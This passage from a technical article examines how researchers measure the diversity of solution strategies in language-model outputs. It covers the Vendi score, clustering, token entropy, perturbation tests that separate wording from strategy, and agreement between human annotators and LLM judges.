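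*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the original score to a family of scores that give different weights to large eigenvalues. The order-2 version, 1/Σλᵢ², depends mostly on the largest eigenvalues. It ranks the two sets correctly, but by a small margin. As the number of rewordings with similarity 0.7 grows, their order-2 score approaches 1/0.7² = 2.04, slightly above the score for two strategies.

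Mean pairwise distance also gets this comparison right, but the example makes that easy by setting the similarity between different strategies to 0. Real solutions to the same problem share notation and set-up even when their strategies differ. If the similarity across the two pairs were 0.8, the mean distance would be 0.13, well below the 0.30 for rewordings. No formula for combining similarities can correct this if the similarities themselves don't distinguish a change of strategy from a change of wording.

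The Vendi score has advantages over average dissimilarity when the similarity measure is good. For two, four and eight equally common and wholly dissimilar groups, the Vendi score is 2, 4 and 8. The average dissimilarity that Friedman and Dieng use for comparison is 0.50, 0.75 and 0.875, so each doubling adds less. They also tested programs that generate molecules. Average dissimilarity ranked one program among the most diverse, but the Vendi score ranked it last because the program had produced clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules.

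When groups have nothing in common, the score also splits exactly into two factors, the effective number of groups and a weighted average of the variation within them. For example, two unrelated strategies, each worded two ways with a similarity of 0.7, score 2 × 1.53 = 3.05. The score could therefore rise because of new strategies or looser wording within the old ones, and the total alone doesn't show which.

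"Effective number" is also easy to read too literally. Four long solutions that use four different strategies have a Vendi score of only 1.10 if their whole-text embeddings have pairwise similarities of 0.98, which is typical of Ju and colleagues' data. Friedman and Dieng warn that every set looks diverse if the similarity function is too sensitive, and uniform if it is not sensitive enough. They add that random noise can score highly, so the score needs to be paired with a measure of quality.

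One remedy is to change how similarity is measured. Jangra and Muresan trained a code-embedding model on 14,195 pairs of programs that LLM judges had rated from identical to very distinct, then calculated Vendi scores from the new embeddings. Calculating the score takes little compute for a few dozen solutions. Finding the eigenvalues for n solutions takes time proportional to n³, or to n × d² when embeddings have d entries and n is much larger than d.

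### Sorting solutions into clusters

The alternative to averaging distances is to sort solutions into strategy clusters and count them. With a distance score, this requires a threshold below which two solutions count as the same. Suppose four solutions have distances A–B 0.10, B–C 0.15, A–C 0.25, C–D 0.30, B–D 0.45 and A–D 0.55. The count depends on the threshold and on the rule for joining a cluster:

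| Threshold | Clusters if one close member is enough to join | Clusters if every member must be close |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.12 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.35 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 1 |

The distances alone can't show which row is right, so the threshold has to come from examples. Jangra and Muresan used the pairs of different human programs for 150 of their problems and set the cosine-distance threshold at 0.23, the 10th percentile of the pairs' distances, so about a tenth of these pairs would still count as matches. They then used the threshold to decide whether a model's program matched either human one. This threshold applies only to their embedding model. On the whole-text embeddings that Ju and colleagues studied, it would put nearly all solutions to a problem in one cluster.

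An LLM judge doesn't need a numerical threshold, but it still has to decide how different two programs must be to count as different algorithms. Jangra and Muresan's six judges broadly agreed on which pairs of programs were more alike, but disagreed more about that cutoff.

Judging solutions in pairs can also give inconsistent results. A judge might reasonably match Blass's hybrid sorting method with both insertion sort and mergesort while keeping those two apart. If a solution can join a cluster by matching any one member, all three count as one strategy. If it must match every member, there are two strategies, and the hybrid could go with either. If a program compares each new solution only with the first member of each cluster, the count depends on the order in which it processes the solutions. Starting with the hybrid gives one cluster, and starting with insertion sort gives two.

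The Vendi score can't be calculated from these verdicts either, because its formula takes the logarithm of each eigenvalue, and a negative number has no real logarithm. With 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, the three-by-three matrix has eigenvalues of about 2.41, 1 and −0.41. When the verdicts are consistent, no eigenvalue is negative, and the score is the effective number of strategies.

Asking a judge to sort a whole set at once forces a consistent answer, though it doesn't remove the borderline cases. It is also far cheaper because it takes fewer requests. Sixty-four solutions make 2,016 pairs to compare, but Lee and colleagues sort them in batches of eight, which takes nine requests including the final comparison. Clustering up to 64 solutions for each of 150 problems cost them about $7 per model.

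The number of clusters grows as researchers sample more solutions, so Lee and colleagues report strategy coverage, or cov@N, the expected number of clusters among N correct solutions. Suppose 60 of 64 correct solutions use one strategy and four use another. A random sample of 16 will include the rare strategy about 69% of the time, so cov@16 is 1.69. A model that used both strategies equally would score almost exactly 2. Like the Vendi score, coverage therefore depends on both the number of strategies and how evenly the model uses them, but rewording a solution affects coverage only if it changes the judge's clusters.

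### Why token entropy doesn't count strategies

Token entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. Researchers who study reinforcement learning often track it because training software can calculate it from probabilities the model has already produced. Entropy is 0 bits when the model is certain, 1 bit when the probability is split evenly between two tokens, and 2 bits when it is split evenly among four.

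Suppose a model is equally likely to begin the cube problem with the bijection or with casework, and the rest of its solution is then fully determined. Its total entropy is 1 bit. Another model always uses the bijection, but at ten points it chooses evenly among "so", "thus", "hence" and "therefore". Its total entropy is 20 bits, which corresponds to about a million equally likely texts that all use the same strategy.

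*SetPO* makes two objections to using entropy as a training target. Token entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, not variation in the meaning of complete solutions. Entropy summed over a solution also grows with length, so rewarding it can favour long-winded answers. Dividing by length removes that advantage but makes strategic choices harder to detect. In a 500-token solution, the single choice between bijection and casework contributes an average of 0.002 bits per token.

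## How can one test whether a score confuses form with content?

In ordinary model output, strategy and wording tend to vary together, so a high diversity score doesn't show which of them produced it. Researchers can find out by building a perturbation set, a collection of texts in which they have changed either the content or the form while keeping the other fixed. If a score rises sharply when only the wording has changed, it isn't measuring strategy.

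### Four kinds of pairs

One way to check whether a list contains a repeated entry is to "sort the list, then look for an item equal to the one before it." The table pairs this solution with four others and gives the distance that a sound score should assign to each pair.

| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same strategy | "Sort the list, then look for an item equal to the previous one." Low distance. | "Put the entries in order. Any repeats are now neighbours, so compare each adjacent pair." Low distance. |
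| Different strategy | "Take the list, then look for an item equal to any one before it." High distance. | "Count the distinct entries. If that number is below the total, something repeats." High distance. |

The solution that begins "Take the list" differs from the original solution by only two words, but it compares each item with every earlier one instead of sorting. For a million entries without repeats, that takes about 500 billion comparisons, while sorting takes about 20 million.

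The distance based on shared word pairs is 0.33 and 0.38 for the two solutions with similar wording, and 1 for both solutions with different wording. It depends almost entirely on wording (the column), when it should depend on strategy (the row).

A useful test needs a reworded solution that keeps the same strategy or a different strategy in similar words, and preferably both. The other two combinations of strategy and wording can't show that a score confuses form with content. A near copy should get a low distance and a new strategy in new words a high one, and a score that measures only wording gets both right.

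### The hardest cell to fill

Rewording a solution is easy, but expressing a different strategy in nearly identical wording is much harder. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, call varying content without changing form "almost impossible", even in the one-sentence replies they worked with.

In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built such a test for single sentences. Swapping words turns "flights from New York to Florida" into "flights from Florida to New York", which has the same words but a different meaning. They combined such swaps with back translation (translating a sentence into another language and back). People then judged whether the sentences were fluent and whether each pair meant the same thing. The collection has 108,463 pairs. The best models of the time, trained on earlier collections, classified fewer than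 40% correctly, and adding PAWS pairs to their training raised this to 85%.

Word swaps don't work well for testing scores on solutions, because swapping two words in a proof usually produces a false statement rather than a new strategy. Someone has to write a second solution that uses a different strategy but keeps the layout and notation of the first.

Newer embedding models still have trouble with this cell. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, used triplets of an original text, a paraphrase, and a text with many of the same words but a different meaning. A model succeeds if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the third text. Embedding models were almost perfect when the third text mostly just changed a name, but they struggled when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour,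 or a relation, such as who does what to whom. Changing "the one before it" to "any one before it" also changes a relation.

Deng (2026), in *Computation Over Geometry*, compared paraphrases with non-paraphrases that had equally high word overlap. Typical embedding models scored a paraphrase pair as more similar than a non-paraphrase pair only 55% to 65% of the time, where chance is 50%. Deng then had language models read both sentences together and trained a simple classifier on the models' internal states. The classifier reached about 90% to 96% for Llama 3, Mistral and the Qwen2.5 models with at least 1.5 billion parameters, but only 76% for the older GPT-2 XL.

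An embedding model processes each text separately, while an LLM judge reads both together, so Deng's result suggests why a judge might detect differences that embedding distance misses. Reading the texts together isn't enough by itself, since three programs that do so but were built to rank search results reached only 55% to 64%. Having the same meaning is also a stricter standard than having the same strategy, because two solutions can make different statements and still share their main idea.

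### Varying temperature, then varying meaning

Tevet and Berant introduced a general way to test diversity scores. A person or a model produces sets of responses while the researchers control one setting that should affect variety. The researchers then calculate the rank correlation between the setting and the score. The correlation is 1 if both put the sets in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

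The tests used three tasks: ending a short story, replying to a Reddit comment and completing a three-word prompt. In one test, language models generated sets of ten responses at 100 temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2. At 0.25, one story about a neighbour's fire repeatedly got the ending "It was a fire". At 1.1, the endings included "It turned out to be a mechanic."

In the other test, people wrote the responses. Each worker first gave five answers to the same prompt, as different as possible in content and structure, then chose one and rephrased it five times, keeping the content and changing the form. This produced 100 sets with high content variety and 100 with low for each task. One low-variety set, for the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", included "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and three more answers with the same meaning.

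The table gives the range of correlations across the three tasks. Distinct n-grams is the share of word sequences in a set that are unique. The Sentence-BERT score is based on the average similarity between embeddings produced by that model. The human score is the average of ten people's ratings.

| Score | Temperature | Content | Content, with word variety matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.76 to 0.91 | 0.33 to 0.57 | −0.01 to 0.12 |
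| Sentence-BERT | 0.65 to 0.80 | 0.59 to 0.77 | 0.60 to 0.75 |
| Human ratings | 0.69 to 0.81 | 0.63 to 0.85 | 0.70 to 0.84 |

Counting word sequences did better than the human raters on every task when temperature varied, and worse on every task when content varied. Tevet and Berant infer that temperature mostly changes the form of a text. That is plausible, though quality may also play a part. High temperatures produce a lot of nonsense, and in pilot experiments people gave low diversity ratings to varied but low-quality sets. Tevet and Berant told the raters to ignore quality, but some may not have been able to.

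A score can track temperature very closely and still be poor at detecting differences in content. If a researcher validates a score by raising the temperature, the score may therefore pass even though it measures wording.

The content test compares only the two cells with different wording, but it doesn't hold form perfectly fixed. Someone who rephrases one sentence five times tends to reuse its words, which is probably why counting word sequences did better than chance. Tevet and Berant corrected for this by sorting the sets by distinct n-grams, dividing them into groups of 40 and drawing equal numbers of high- and low-content sets from each group. In this subset, word variety barely predicts content. The last column of the table shows results for 200 sets per task from the subset. Human ratings scored about 0.1 higher than Sentence-BERT on every task.

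People also find it hard to separate form from content. When Tevet and Berant asked raters to judge only the form of Reddit replies, the ratings still correlated at 0.56 with content variety, not far below the 0.63 for general ratings.

### Sentences about everyday scenes

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) tested 12 scores on a task where a model must write sensible sentences containing given words, such as "dog", "throw", "frisbee" and "catch". Three language models each wrote four sentences for every group of words. The researchers then altered these sets of sentences in two directions.

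In one experiment, researchers reduced variety by replacing some sentences with paraphrases of others, until three of the four sentences were versions of one. To reduce quality, they asked for nonsense, shuffled the nouns and pronouns within a sentence, or shuffled all the words, as in "catches I dog frisbee it throw the the after."

GPT-4o rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged five ratings. They compared pairs of sets of similar quality and dropped pairs whose ratings differed by less than 0.5. A score's accuracy is the share of the remaining pairs that it ranks the same way GPT-4o does. Embedding-based scores were 71.9% to 81.1% accurate, and n-gram-based scores were 47.5% to 74.0% accurate.

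That looks like a clear win for embeddings, but much of the gap comes from the nonsense. These are the accuracies by quality, as ranges across the three models that wrote the sentences:

| Score | Sensible sets | Nonsensical or shuffled sets |
|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU, with runs of up to three words | 66.6% to 73.5% | 27.6% to 39.8% |
| Mean distance between embeddings | 71.7% to 74.4% | 69.6% to 87.2% |
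| Vendi score of order 0.5, on embeddings | 72.3% to 80.2% | 69.8% to 88.2% |

For sensible sentences by GPT-4-turbo, Self-BLEU was slightly more accurate than mean embedding distance, at 73.5% against 72.3%. On the poor sets it did worse than chance, because on average it scored fully shuffled sentences as the most varied and grammatical nonsense as the least. Mean embedding distance gave the opposite order, which evidently matched GPT-4o's ratings. This difference matters if a model sometimes produces gibberish, but it matters little when comparing correct solutions.

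The paraphrased sets give a cleaner result because their ranking doesn't depend on GPT-4o. A set with three versions of one sentence should score lower than the original four sentences, and on average most scores fell. However, a score based on the entropy of word pairs rose slightly, from 9.52 to 9.66, because paraphrasing added new word pairs faster than it repeated old ones.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two similar tasks. On one, n-grams (73.8% to 77.3%) and embeddings (76.4% to 77.4%) were about equally accurate. On the other, embeddings were more accurate by at least four points. Their recommendation to use embeddings for this kind of writing seems reasonable, although GPT-4o's ratings are an imperfect standard. The ratings matched human choices 80.6% of the time in a check of 70 pairs, but the check used only sensible pairs, so it didn't cover the sets that produced the largest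 gaps.

### Shared text and rewording in mathematics

Lee and colleagues examined why the usual scores fail on mathematical solutions. One reason is that correct solutions share some text even when their strategies differ, such as restated conditions, common set-up and the format of the answer.

The researchers measured word overlap by taking each word in a solution, calculating the share of correct solutions that contain it, and averaging over all the words. Across 20 problems, the median overlap was 61.2%. This figure includes ordinary words such as "the", so not all of it reflects mathematical set-up. They then split the problems at the median overlap and compared the scores with human labels. Both word-pair distance and embedding distance were much worse at separating strategies on the problems with more overlap. The size of the effect is uncertain because each half had only ten problems.

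One of their examples shows how this happens. The problem is to find the length of CD, the line that divides the angle at C in half, in a triangle with sides AB = 9, BC = 12 and AC = 15. Six solutions by one model all use the angle bisector theorem to find that D divides AB into lengths of 5 and 4. Four then apply a formula for the length of an angle bisector, one uses Stewart's theorem and one uses the law of cosines. All six get 4√10.

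The choice of method affects only the last part of each solution. The four solutions that apply the formula don't use the lengths 5 and 4 in their final calculation. The text they share with the other two solutions is therefore unnecessary to their argument, but it makes all six look alike.

Rewording can make a score treat solutions with the same strategy as different. Lee and colleagues had a model write three paraphrases of each solution at each of two levels. The lighter level changed only local wording or notation, for example y = mx + b to mx − y + b = 0. The heavier level also changed the presentation, for example from detailed to compact. Even after the lighter rewrites, solutions with the same strategy scored as further apart than solutions with different strategies. The heavier rewrites increased the distance only a little more.

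A distance based on shared word pairs can rate a reworded solution as more different than one with a new strategy, because shared set-up text lowers the distance and rewording raises it. Suppose two solutions use different strategies and have 100 distinct word pairs each, but share 60 of them because of a common set-up. Their distance is 1 − 60/140 = 0.57. If someone rewords a third solution so that it still has 100 distinct word pairs but keeps only 50 of the originals, the distance between the two versions is 1 − 50/150 = 0.67.

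The comparison in the rewriting experiment was somewhat lopsided, because Lee and colleagues compared reworded pairs with different-strategy pairs in their original wording. Rewording the different-strategy pairs would probably have increased their distances too. The experiment shows that realistic rewording can increase the distance between solutions more than a change of strategy does, but not how often this happens in a model's normal output.

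### Can a score detect one more strategy?

Lee and colleagues also tested whether scores can rank whole sets, a test they call concordance. For each problem, they sampled 32 solutions from a base model, kept the correct ones and had an LLM judge sort them into strategy clusters. They then drew two sets of four solutions, one with n strategies and the other with n + 1, and checked whether a score ranked the second set higher. They repeated this 500 times per problem and averaged the success rate over problems, which would be 50% for guessing.

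The test has three tiers. Tier 1 compares one strategy with two, Tier 2 compares two with three, and Tier 3 compares three with four. The researchers tested word-pair distance, Self-BLEU, embedding distance, the share of distinct equations, and Ju and colleagues' Reasoning Path Divergence. All performed well in Tier 1 and much worse in Tiers 2 and 3. The pattern was the same for three base models, other embedding models and sets of six solutions. It was also the same for the three distance scores on harder olympiad problems.

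Lee and colleagues explain that when solutions all use the same strategy, they look nearly identical, so even a crude score separates them from a mixed set. Two mixed sets already vary a lot on the surface, and one more strategy makes little difference.

Part of the drop also follows from arithmetic. Four solutions form six pairs, and the table shows how many of them have different strategies when the solutions are divided as evenly as possible among the strategies. The last column assumes an average distance of 0.30 between solutions with the same strategy and 0.40 between solutions with different strategies.

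| Strategies in the set | Solutions per strategy | Pairs with different strategies | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 of 6 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 2, 2 | 4 of 6 | 0.367 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 1 | 5 of 6 | 0.383 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6 of 6 | 0.400 |

Moving from one strategy to two raises the mean distance by 0.067, but each further strategy adds only 0.017. Random differences in wording don't shrink in the same way, so even a score that responds moderately well to strategy would do much worse in Tiers 2 and 3.

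To check whether averaging caused the problem, Lee and colleagues tested individual pairs, measuring how often two solutions with different strategies were farther apart than two with the same strategy. The results were in about the same range as Tier 1. Embedding distance was the weakest for all three base models, and Reasoning Path Divergence, which summarizes each step, was no better than counting word pairs. The researchers conclude that the distances caused the problem, not the averaging.

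That conclusion is right about the errors on single pairs, because nothing is averaged there. It doesn't explain why the same distances do much worse in Tiers 2 and 3, which is probably partly due to the small change in the average. The tiers also use different problems, because few problems have solutions in four strategies. For one base model, 178 problems were suitable for Tier 1 and only 58 for Tier 3.

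### Why embeddings can work for sentences and fail for solutions

Zhang and colleagues' results on everyday sentences and Lee and colleagues' results on mathematics concern very different texts, which may explain why they seem to conflict. The everyday sentences average about 13 words, of which usually three to five are compulsory. Most of the remaining words help determine what the sentence is about, which is what embedding models are built to compare. Two solutions to the same mathematical problem are about the same thing. They may share most of their text and differ in one decisive step, which contributes little to an embedding of the whole solution.

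The easier contrast, replacing varied sentences with paraphrases, is close to Lee and colleagues' Tier 1, where all the scores performed well on mathematics too. Zhang and colleagues had no equivalent of Tier 3, in which the sets differ by one idea among several.

The judgments used as ground truth also follow different criteria. GPT-4o's instructions for rating the everyday sentences listed low similarity in both wording and meaning as signs of diversity, so a score could match its ratings partly by detecting new words. Lee and colleagues instructed their judge to ignore new wording.

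The results probably differ mainly because the amount of shared text differs, and the split between problems with high and low overlap supports this. A good result on short sentences is therefore weak evidence that a score will work on long solutions.

### How reliable are the labels?

A perturbation set depends on accurate labels, but a model writing the rewordings may change the content by accident. Zhang and colleagues' instructions for paraphrasing sentences allowed a change of tense, but "the dog caught the frisbee" and "the dog will catch the frisbee" make different claims. In mathematics, rewriting the equation of a line as mx − y + b = 0 does not by itself change the strategy. But that form suits the standard formula for the distance from a point to a line, and a model rewriting a whole solution could easily switch to that formula. The pair would still be labeled "same strategy",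 and a score that correctly detected the new method would count as wrong.

Concordance depends on an LLM judge, whose clusters are treated as correct. If the judge separates solutions because of their notation, scores that measure notation will look better than they should. The judge's labels are also more likely to be wrong in the higher tiers. Suppose the judge is right 90% of the time when it separates two groups, and its errors are independent. A set with two strategies needs one separation, so its label is right 90% of the time, but a set with four strategies needs six, which are all right only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Even a perfect score would then seem to get worse from Tier 1 to Tier 3.

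Lee and colleagues reran the stages that depend on a judge, using a second model, Claude Sonnet 5, and reached the same conclusions. This agreement makes it less likely that a quirk of one model explains the results, though two models can share a bias. Their evidence on shared text is less vulnerable to such bias because it uses 80 pairs that people labelled. On those pairs, both word-pair distance and embedding distance made errors in both directions.

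### Building a set for a new domain

These studies suggest a procedure for testing scores in another field, such as programming or experimental design.

1. **Choose problems with several workable strategies.** Write down what counts as a strategy before collecting solutions. Easy problems may be useless: when Lee and colleagues looked for problems with at least three strategies that a small model could carry out, only 9 of 1,319 in GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, qualified. In the harder OlympiadBench, 328 of 675 did.
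2. **Fill all four cells for each original solution.** Ask for light rewrites of wording and notation separately from changes of layout, so that the results show which matters. For the hardest cell, have an expert write a different strategy using the original's set-up, notation and sentence structure.
3. **Have people check every pair.** They should confirm that both solutions are correct and judge whether the strategy is the same, without knowing which label the pair is meant to have. Keep the pairs they disagree on in a separate group.
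4. **Match the wording.** Sort the pairs by word overlap and draw equal numbers of same-strategy and different-strategy pairs from each band, as Tevet and Berant did with sets. Continue until word overlap alone predicts the label no better than chance. In one of his tests, Deng also used each original exactly twice, once in a "same" pair and once in a "different" pair, so that nothing about the original could reveal the label.
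5. **Test pairs before sets.** Report the results for each cell separately, because good results on near copies can hide failures on rewordings. Then build sets of equal size with known numbers of strategies, and state how many pairs in each set combine different strategies.
6. **Reserve some problems for the final test.** Use other problems to choose a distance threshold or write a judge's instructions. Lee and colleagues developed their judge's instructions on separate examples and used the 80 human-labelled pairs only for the final check.

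## Do experts, model judges and embeddings agree on what counts as the same strategy?

Counting strategies requires many decisions about whether two solutions use the same strategy. Researchers check these decisions by having two people, two models, or a person and a model label the same solutions independently, and then comparing the labels.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two annotators who answer at random will still agree some of the time. Suppose two people label pairs of solutions "same strategy" or "different strategy" and agree on 80% of them. If each answers "same" for half the pairs, they would agree on 0.5² + 0.5² = 50% of pairs by chance. If each answers "same" for four-fifths of the pairs, chance agreement rises to 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%.

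Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In the first case, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60. In the second, it is (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement with kappa can reverse a comparison. Yang and colleagues had two models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, label 924 model-written solutions by validity and strategy. The models agreed on 93.9% of validity verdicts and only 85.4% of strategy labels, but kappa was higher for strategy (0.805) than for validity (0.651). Most solutions were valid, so chance alone would produce about 82% agreement on validity. Strategy labels had more possible values, and chance agreement on them was only about 25%.

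### The studies side by side

Three further studies add evidence from mathematics, programming and formal proof. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, tested an embedding method against labels from two university faculty members. Lee, Chon and colleagues (2025), in *How Diversely Can Language Models Solve Problems?*, counted the algorithms in model-written code. Somani (2026), in *PriorProof*, asked mathematicians which of two proofs takes the less standard route. This differs from asking whether the proofs share a strategy, but it calls for a similar judgement.

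| Study | What was labelled | Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 80 pairs of mathematical solutions, same or different | Two people | 80% |
| | The same pairs | GPT-5.2 and the final human labels | 85% |
| Yang and colleagues | Strategies in human solutions to 30 problems | Two people | 93.3%, kappa 0.865 |
| | 924 model solutions, matched to a list of strategies | Two models | 85.4%, kappa 0.805 |
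| | 261 solutions on which the two models agreed | A person and the models' shared label | 84.7%, kappa 0.793 |
| Fu and colleagues | 600 pairs of mathematical solutions, same or different | Two people | Kappa 0.82 |
| | A separate set of labelled pairs | Embedding clusters and human labels | Precision 0.88, recall 0.84 |
| Lee, Chon and colleagues | Pairs of programs | People | Kappa 0.58, falling to 0.25 for very different texts |
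| Jangra and Muresan | 100 pairs of programs, on a four-point scale | Each of six models and the other five | AUC about 0.85 |
| | The same pairs | Embeddings and the six models | AUC 0.709 |
| | The same pairs | Dependency graphs and the six models | AUC 0.657 |
| Somani | 76 pairs of formal proofs, which is less standard | Two people | Kappa 0.46 to 0.55 |
| | The same pairs | The best model set-up and the human majority | 78.9% |

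AUC is the probability that a score puts a pair labeled "different" in the reference further apart than a pair labeled "same." Random guessing gives 0.5.

### Disputed pairs in mathematics

Lee and colleagues recruited 17 annotators, all with at least a bachelor's degree in an engineering-related field, and had two of them label each pair. The two agreed on 64 of the 80 pairs, and the researchers settled the other 16. The researchers had chosen the pairs so that, by their own labels, half shared a strategy, which means kappa was probably about 0.60.

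Agreement was 91% for intermediate algebra but 67% for geometry and 67% for counting and probability. These percentages are consistent with 4 disputed pairs out of 44 in algebra and 12 out of 36 in the other two subjects. If half the pairs in each subject shared a strategy, kappa would be about 0.82 in algebra and 0.33 in the other two. The low agreement in counting isn't surprising, since it is hard to decide whether inclusion–exclusion and casework are one strategy in the cube-tower problem.

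The judge, GPT-5.2, matched the final label on 68 of 80 pairs (85%). It matched 62 of the 64 undisputed pairs but only 6 of the 16 disputed ones, where random guessing would average 8. Guessing would do this badly or worse about 23% of the time, so the result doesn't show that the judge is worse than guessing on hard cases. But nearly all the evidence for the judge comes from pairs on which people already agreed. One possible cause of the low score on disputed pairs is that the judge, unlike the annotators, was told to merge solutions when in doubt.

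Lee and colleagues describe the judge's 85% as comparable to the 80% between people, but the judge was compared with labels that the researchers had already settled, while each annotator was compared with another annotator. Averaging the judge's agreement with each annotator gives a like-for-like comparison. On a disputed pair, the judge must match exactly one of the two people, so the pair counts as half a match. The average is then (62 + 8) / 80 = 87.5%, so the judge agreed with a single annotator more often, on average, than the two annotators agreed with each other.

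Claude Sonnet 5, the second judge, also matched 85% of the final labels but made different mistakes. It was right on 57 of the undisputed pairs and therefore on 11 of the disputed ones. Its average agreement with a single annotator is about 81%. Although the two judges have the same overall score, they must disagree with each other on at least 10 of the 80 pairs, because their scores differ by five within each group.

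The sample is also small. Even if the 80 pairs were independent, a result of 85% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 76% to 91%. The real uncertainty is probably larger because the pairs came from only 20 problems.

### Matching solutions to a list

Yang and colleagues' kappa of 0.865 between people is much higher than 0.60, but it measures agreement on an easier task. Two pairs of coders read human solutions and named the strategies they found. Because the coders often used different names, the researchers first matched the names to shared slots, an average of six per problem, and then checked whether both coders had marked each slot as present. The researchers had therefore settled some questions about which strategies were the same before they measured agreement.

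Many of the agreements are probably on slots that both coders left empty, since the finished lists average only 2.7 strategies per problem. If each coder filled about 80 of the 180 slots, the reported agreement implies that both filled about 74 of the 86 slots (86%) that at least one of them filled. Agreement also differed between the two pairs of coders, with kappas of 0.786 and 0.934.

The two models had a more structured task than Lee and colleagues' judge. They received the problem's list of strategies and four worked examples, and matched each solution to a listed strategy or marked it as new. People decided the 184 cases where the models disagreed on any field. They also checked a sample of the remaining cases, and that check produced the kappa of 0.793.

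That sample excludes the solutions on which the models disagreed, which are presumably the hardest, so agreement between people and either model over all 924 solutions would probably be lower. Even in this sample, the human coder rejected about 40 of the 261 labels that both models had chosen. At that rate, people would change roughly 110 labels among the 740 solutions without a disagreement. Disagreement between the models helps find doubtful cases, but it misses a good number of them.

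### Why code is harder to label

Jangra and Muresan decided against using human labels to determine which human-written programs used different algorithms. They cite annotation results from Lee, Chon and colleagues, in which agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, fell as programs grew further apart in edit distance, the number of small changes needed to turn one text into another. Kappa was 0.58 for distances of 100 to 500 and 0.25 above 500. The average distance in Jangra and Muresan's collection was at least 1,800.

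Jangra and Muresan instead asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to rate each pair as identical, a variation, distinct or very distinct. The rank correlations between models ranged from about 0.46 to 0.74, but each model's ratings were good at separating the pairs that most of the other five judged the same from those they judged different. Jangra and Muresan therefore attribute most of the disagreement to differences in where the models set the cutoff between "same" and "different".

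A count of strategies depends heavily on whether variations are treated as the same strategy. In the embedding model's 14,195 training pairs, the majority rating from three models was "identical" for 4,465 pairs and "variation" for 2,880, so 52% of the pairs match if variations are included and 31% if they are not.

Using the six-model majority as the reference also favours other models as judges, since models may share tendencies that people don't. An embedding's AUC of 0.709 measures how well it reproduces those models' verdicts, which could differ from an expert's. On another 700 pairs, with extra borderline cases, the same embedding model scored 0.686 and dependency graphs scored 0.577. Training on the models' ratings raised the embedding score to 0.727.

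Jangra and Muresan also tested a small model judge, Llama-3.1-8B, which Lee, Chon and colleagues had used to sort programs by algorithm. It did about as well as the untrained embedding model, though it is more than three times as large.

One check didn't depend on the six models. It used Python programs that two other researchers, Rui Zhang and Zhichao Lu, had paired by hand. Six pairs had different texts but the same behaviour, such as recursive and iterative versions of one search. Seventeen had different behaviour, such as quicksort and bubble sort. Training the embeddings lowered the average similarity from 0.97 to 0.87 for the same-behaviour pairs and from 0.89 to 0.65 for the different-behaviour pairs. The wider gap is encouraging, but averages over so few pairs don't show how often individual pairs would fall on the wrong side of a threshold.

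### Judges that change their answers

A model judge's decisions can also change from one run to the next. Somani showed raters 76 pairs of formal proofs in topology and showed 12 of those pairs three times, for a total of 100 decisions. The best model set-up, GPT-5-mini with strict instructions, matched the majority of three mathematicians on 60 of the 76 pairs. When Somani ran it again with identical settings, 17 of its 100 decisions changed.

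This limits accuracy because, with only two possible answers, exactly one of the two runs is right about each changed decision. Even if every unchanged decision were correct, the two runs would average at most 83 + 8.5 = 91.5%. A majority vote over several runs would reduce this random error but wouldn't correct a preference the model shows every time.

Human raters can be unreliable too. Somani hired four topology mathematicians at $1,500 each. One spent a median of about seven seconds on pairs meant to take 90 to 120, and gave the same answer all three times for only 4 of the 12 repeated pairs, where guessing would give 3. Somani excluded this rater after calculating results with all four, so the decision wasn't blind. The other three raters and the model set-ups were each consistent on 9 to 11 of the repeated pairs. Somani had picked the repeated pairs by hand as clear contrasts, so the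 changed decisions probably came mostly from closer cases.

### Why embeddings fail in one study and work in another

Lee and colleagues found that embedding distance was the weakest of three distance scores at telling strategies apart. Fu and colleagues used embeddings to group solutions into clusters. People had labelled 88% of the pairs that shared a cluster as "same" (a precision of 0.88), and the method put 84% of all "same" pairs in one cluster (a recall of 0.84).

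Their method has four steps:

1. Remove the final answer from each solution and compute an embedding of the remaining reasoning.
2. Merge the closest groups of solutions to a problem, using the average distance between their members.
3. Stop merging at a distance threshold that worked best on one set of human-labelled pairs.
4. Freeze the threshold and test it on other labelled pairs.

The tuned threshold explains part of the difference, since a threshold from another task could put nearly everything in one cluster. But tuning can't change the order of the distances. If a reworded solution is further from the original than a solution with a new strategy is, no threshold will classify both correctly. Lee and colleagues measured this kind of error.

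They also compared pairs within a single problem, whereas Fu and colleagues used one threshold for all problems. If some problems have nearly identical solutions and others have very different ones, a single threshold can classify many pairs correctly by separating the two kinds of problem, but it could still do poorly on two similar-looking pairs from the same problem.

The pairs were probably also clearer. Fu and colleagues' annotators had a kappa of 0.82, compared with an estimated 0.60 for Lee and colleagues' annotators, who judged solutions to problems with at least three workable strategies each. Coarse distinctions are easier for both people and embeddings to make. Removing the final answers should help a little, because correct solutions share them, but the restated conditions and common set-up remain. The choice of embedding model seems to matter less, since Lee and colleagues found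 the same pattern with several models.

Precision and recall are also hard to interpret without knowing what fraction of pairs share a strategy. If half do, Fu and colleagues' figures imply that the method wrongly joins about 11% of the pairs with different strategies. If four-fifths do, the same figures imply that it wrongly joins about 46%.

### From wrong pairs to wrong counts

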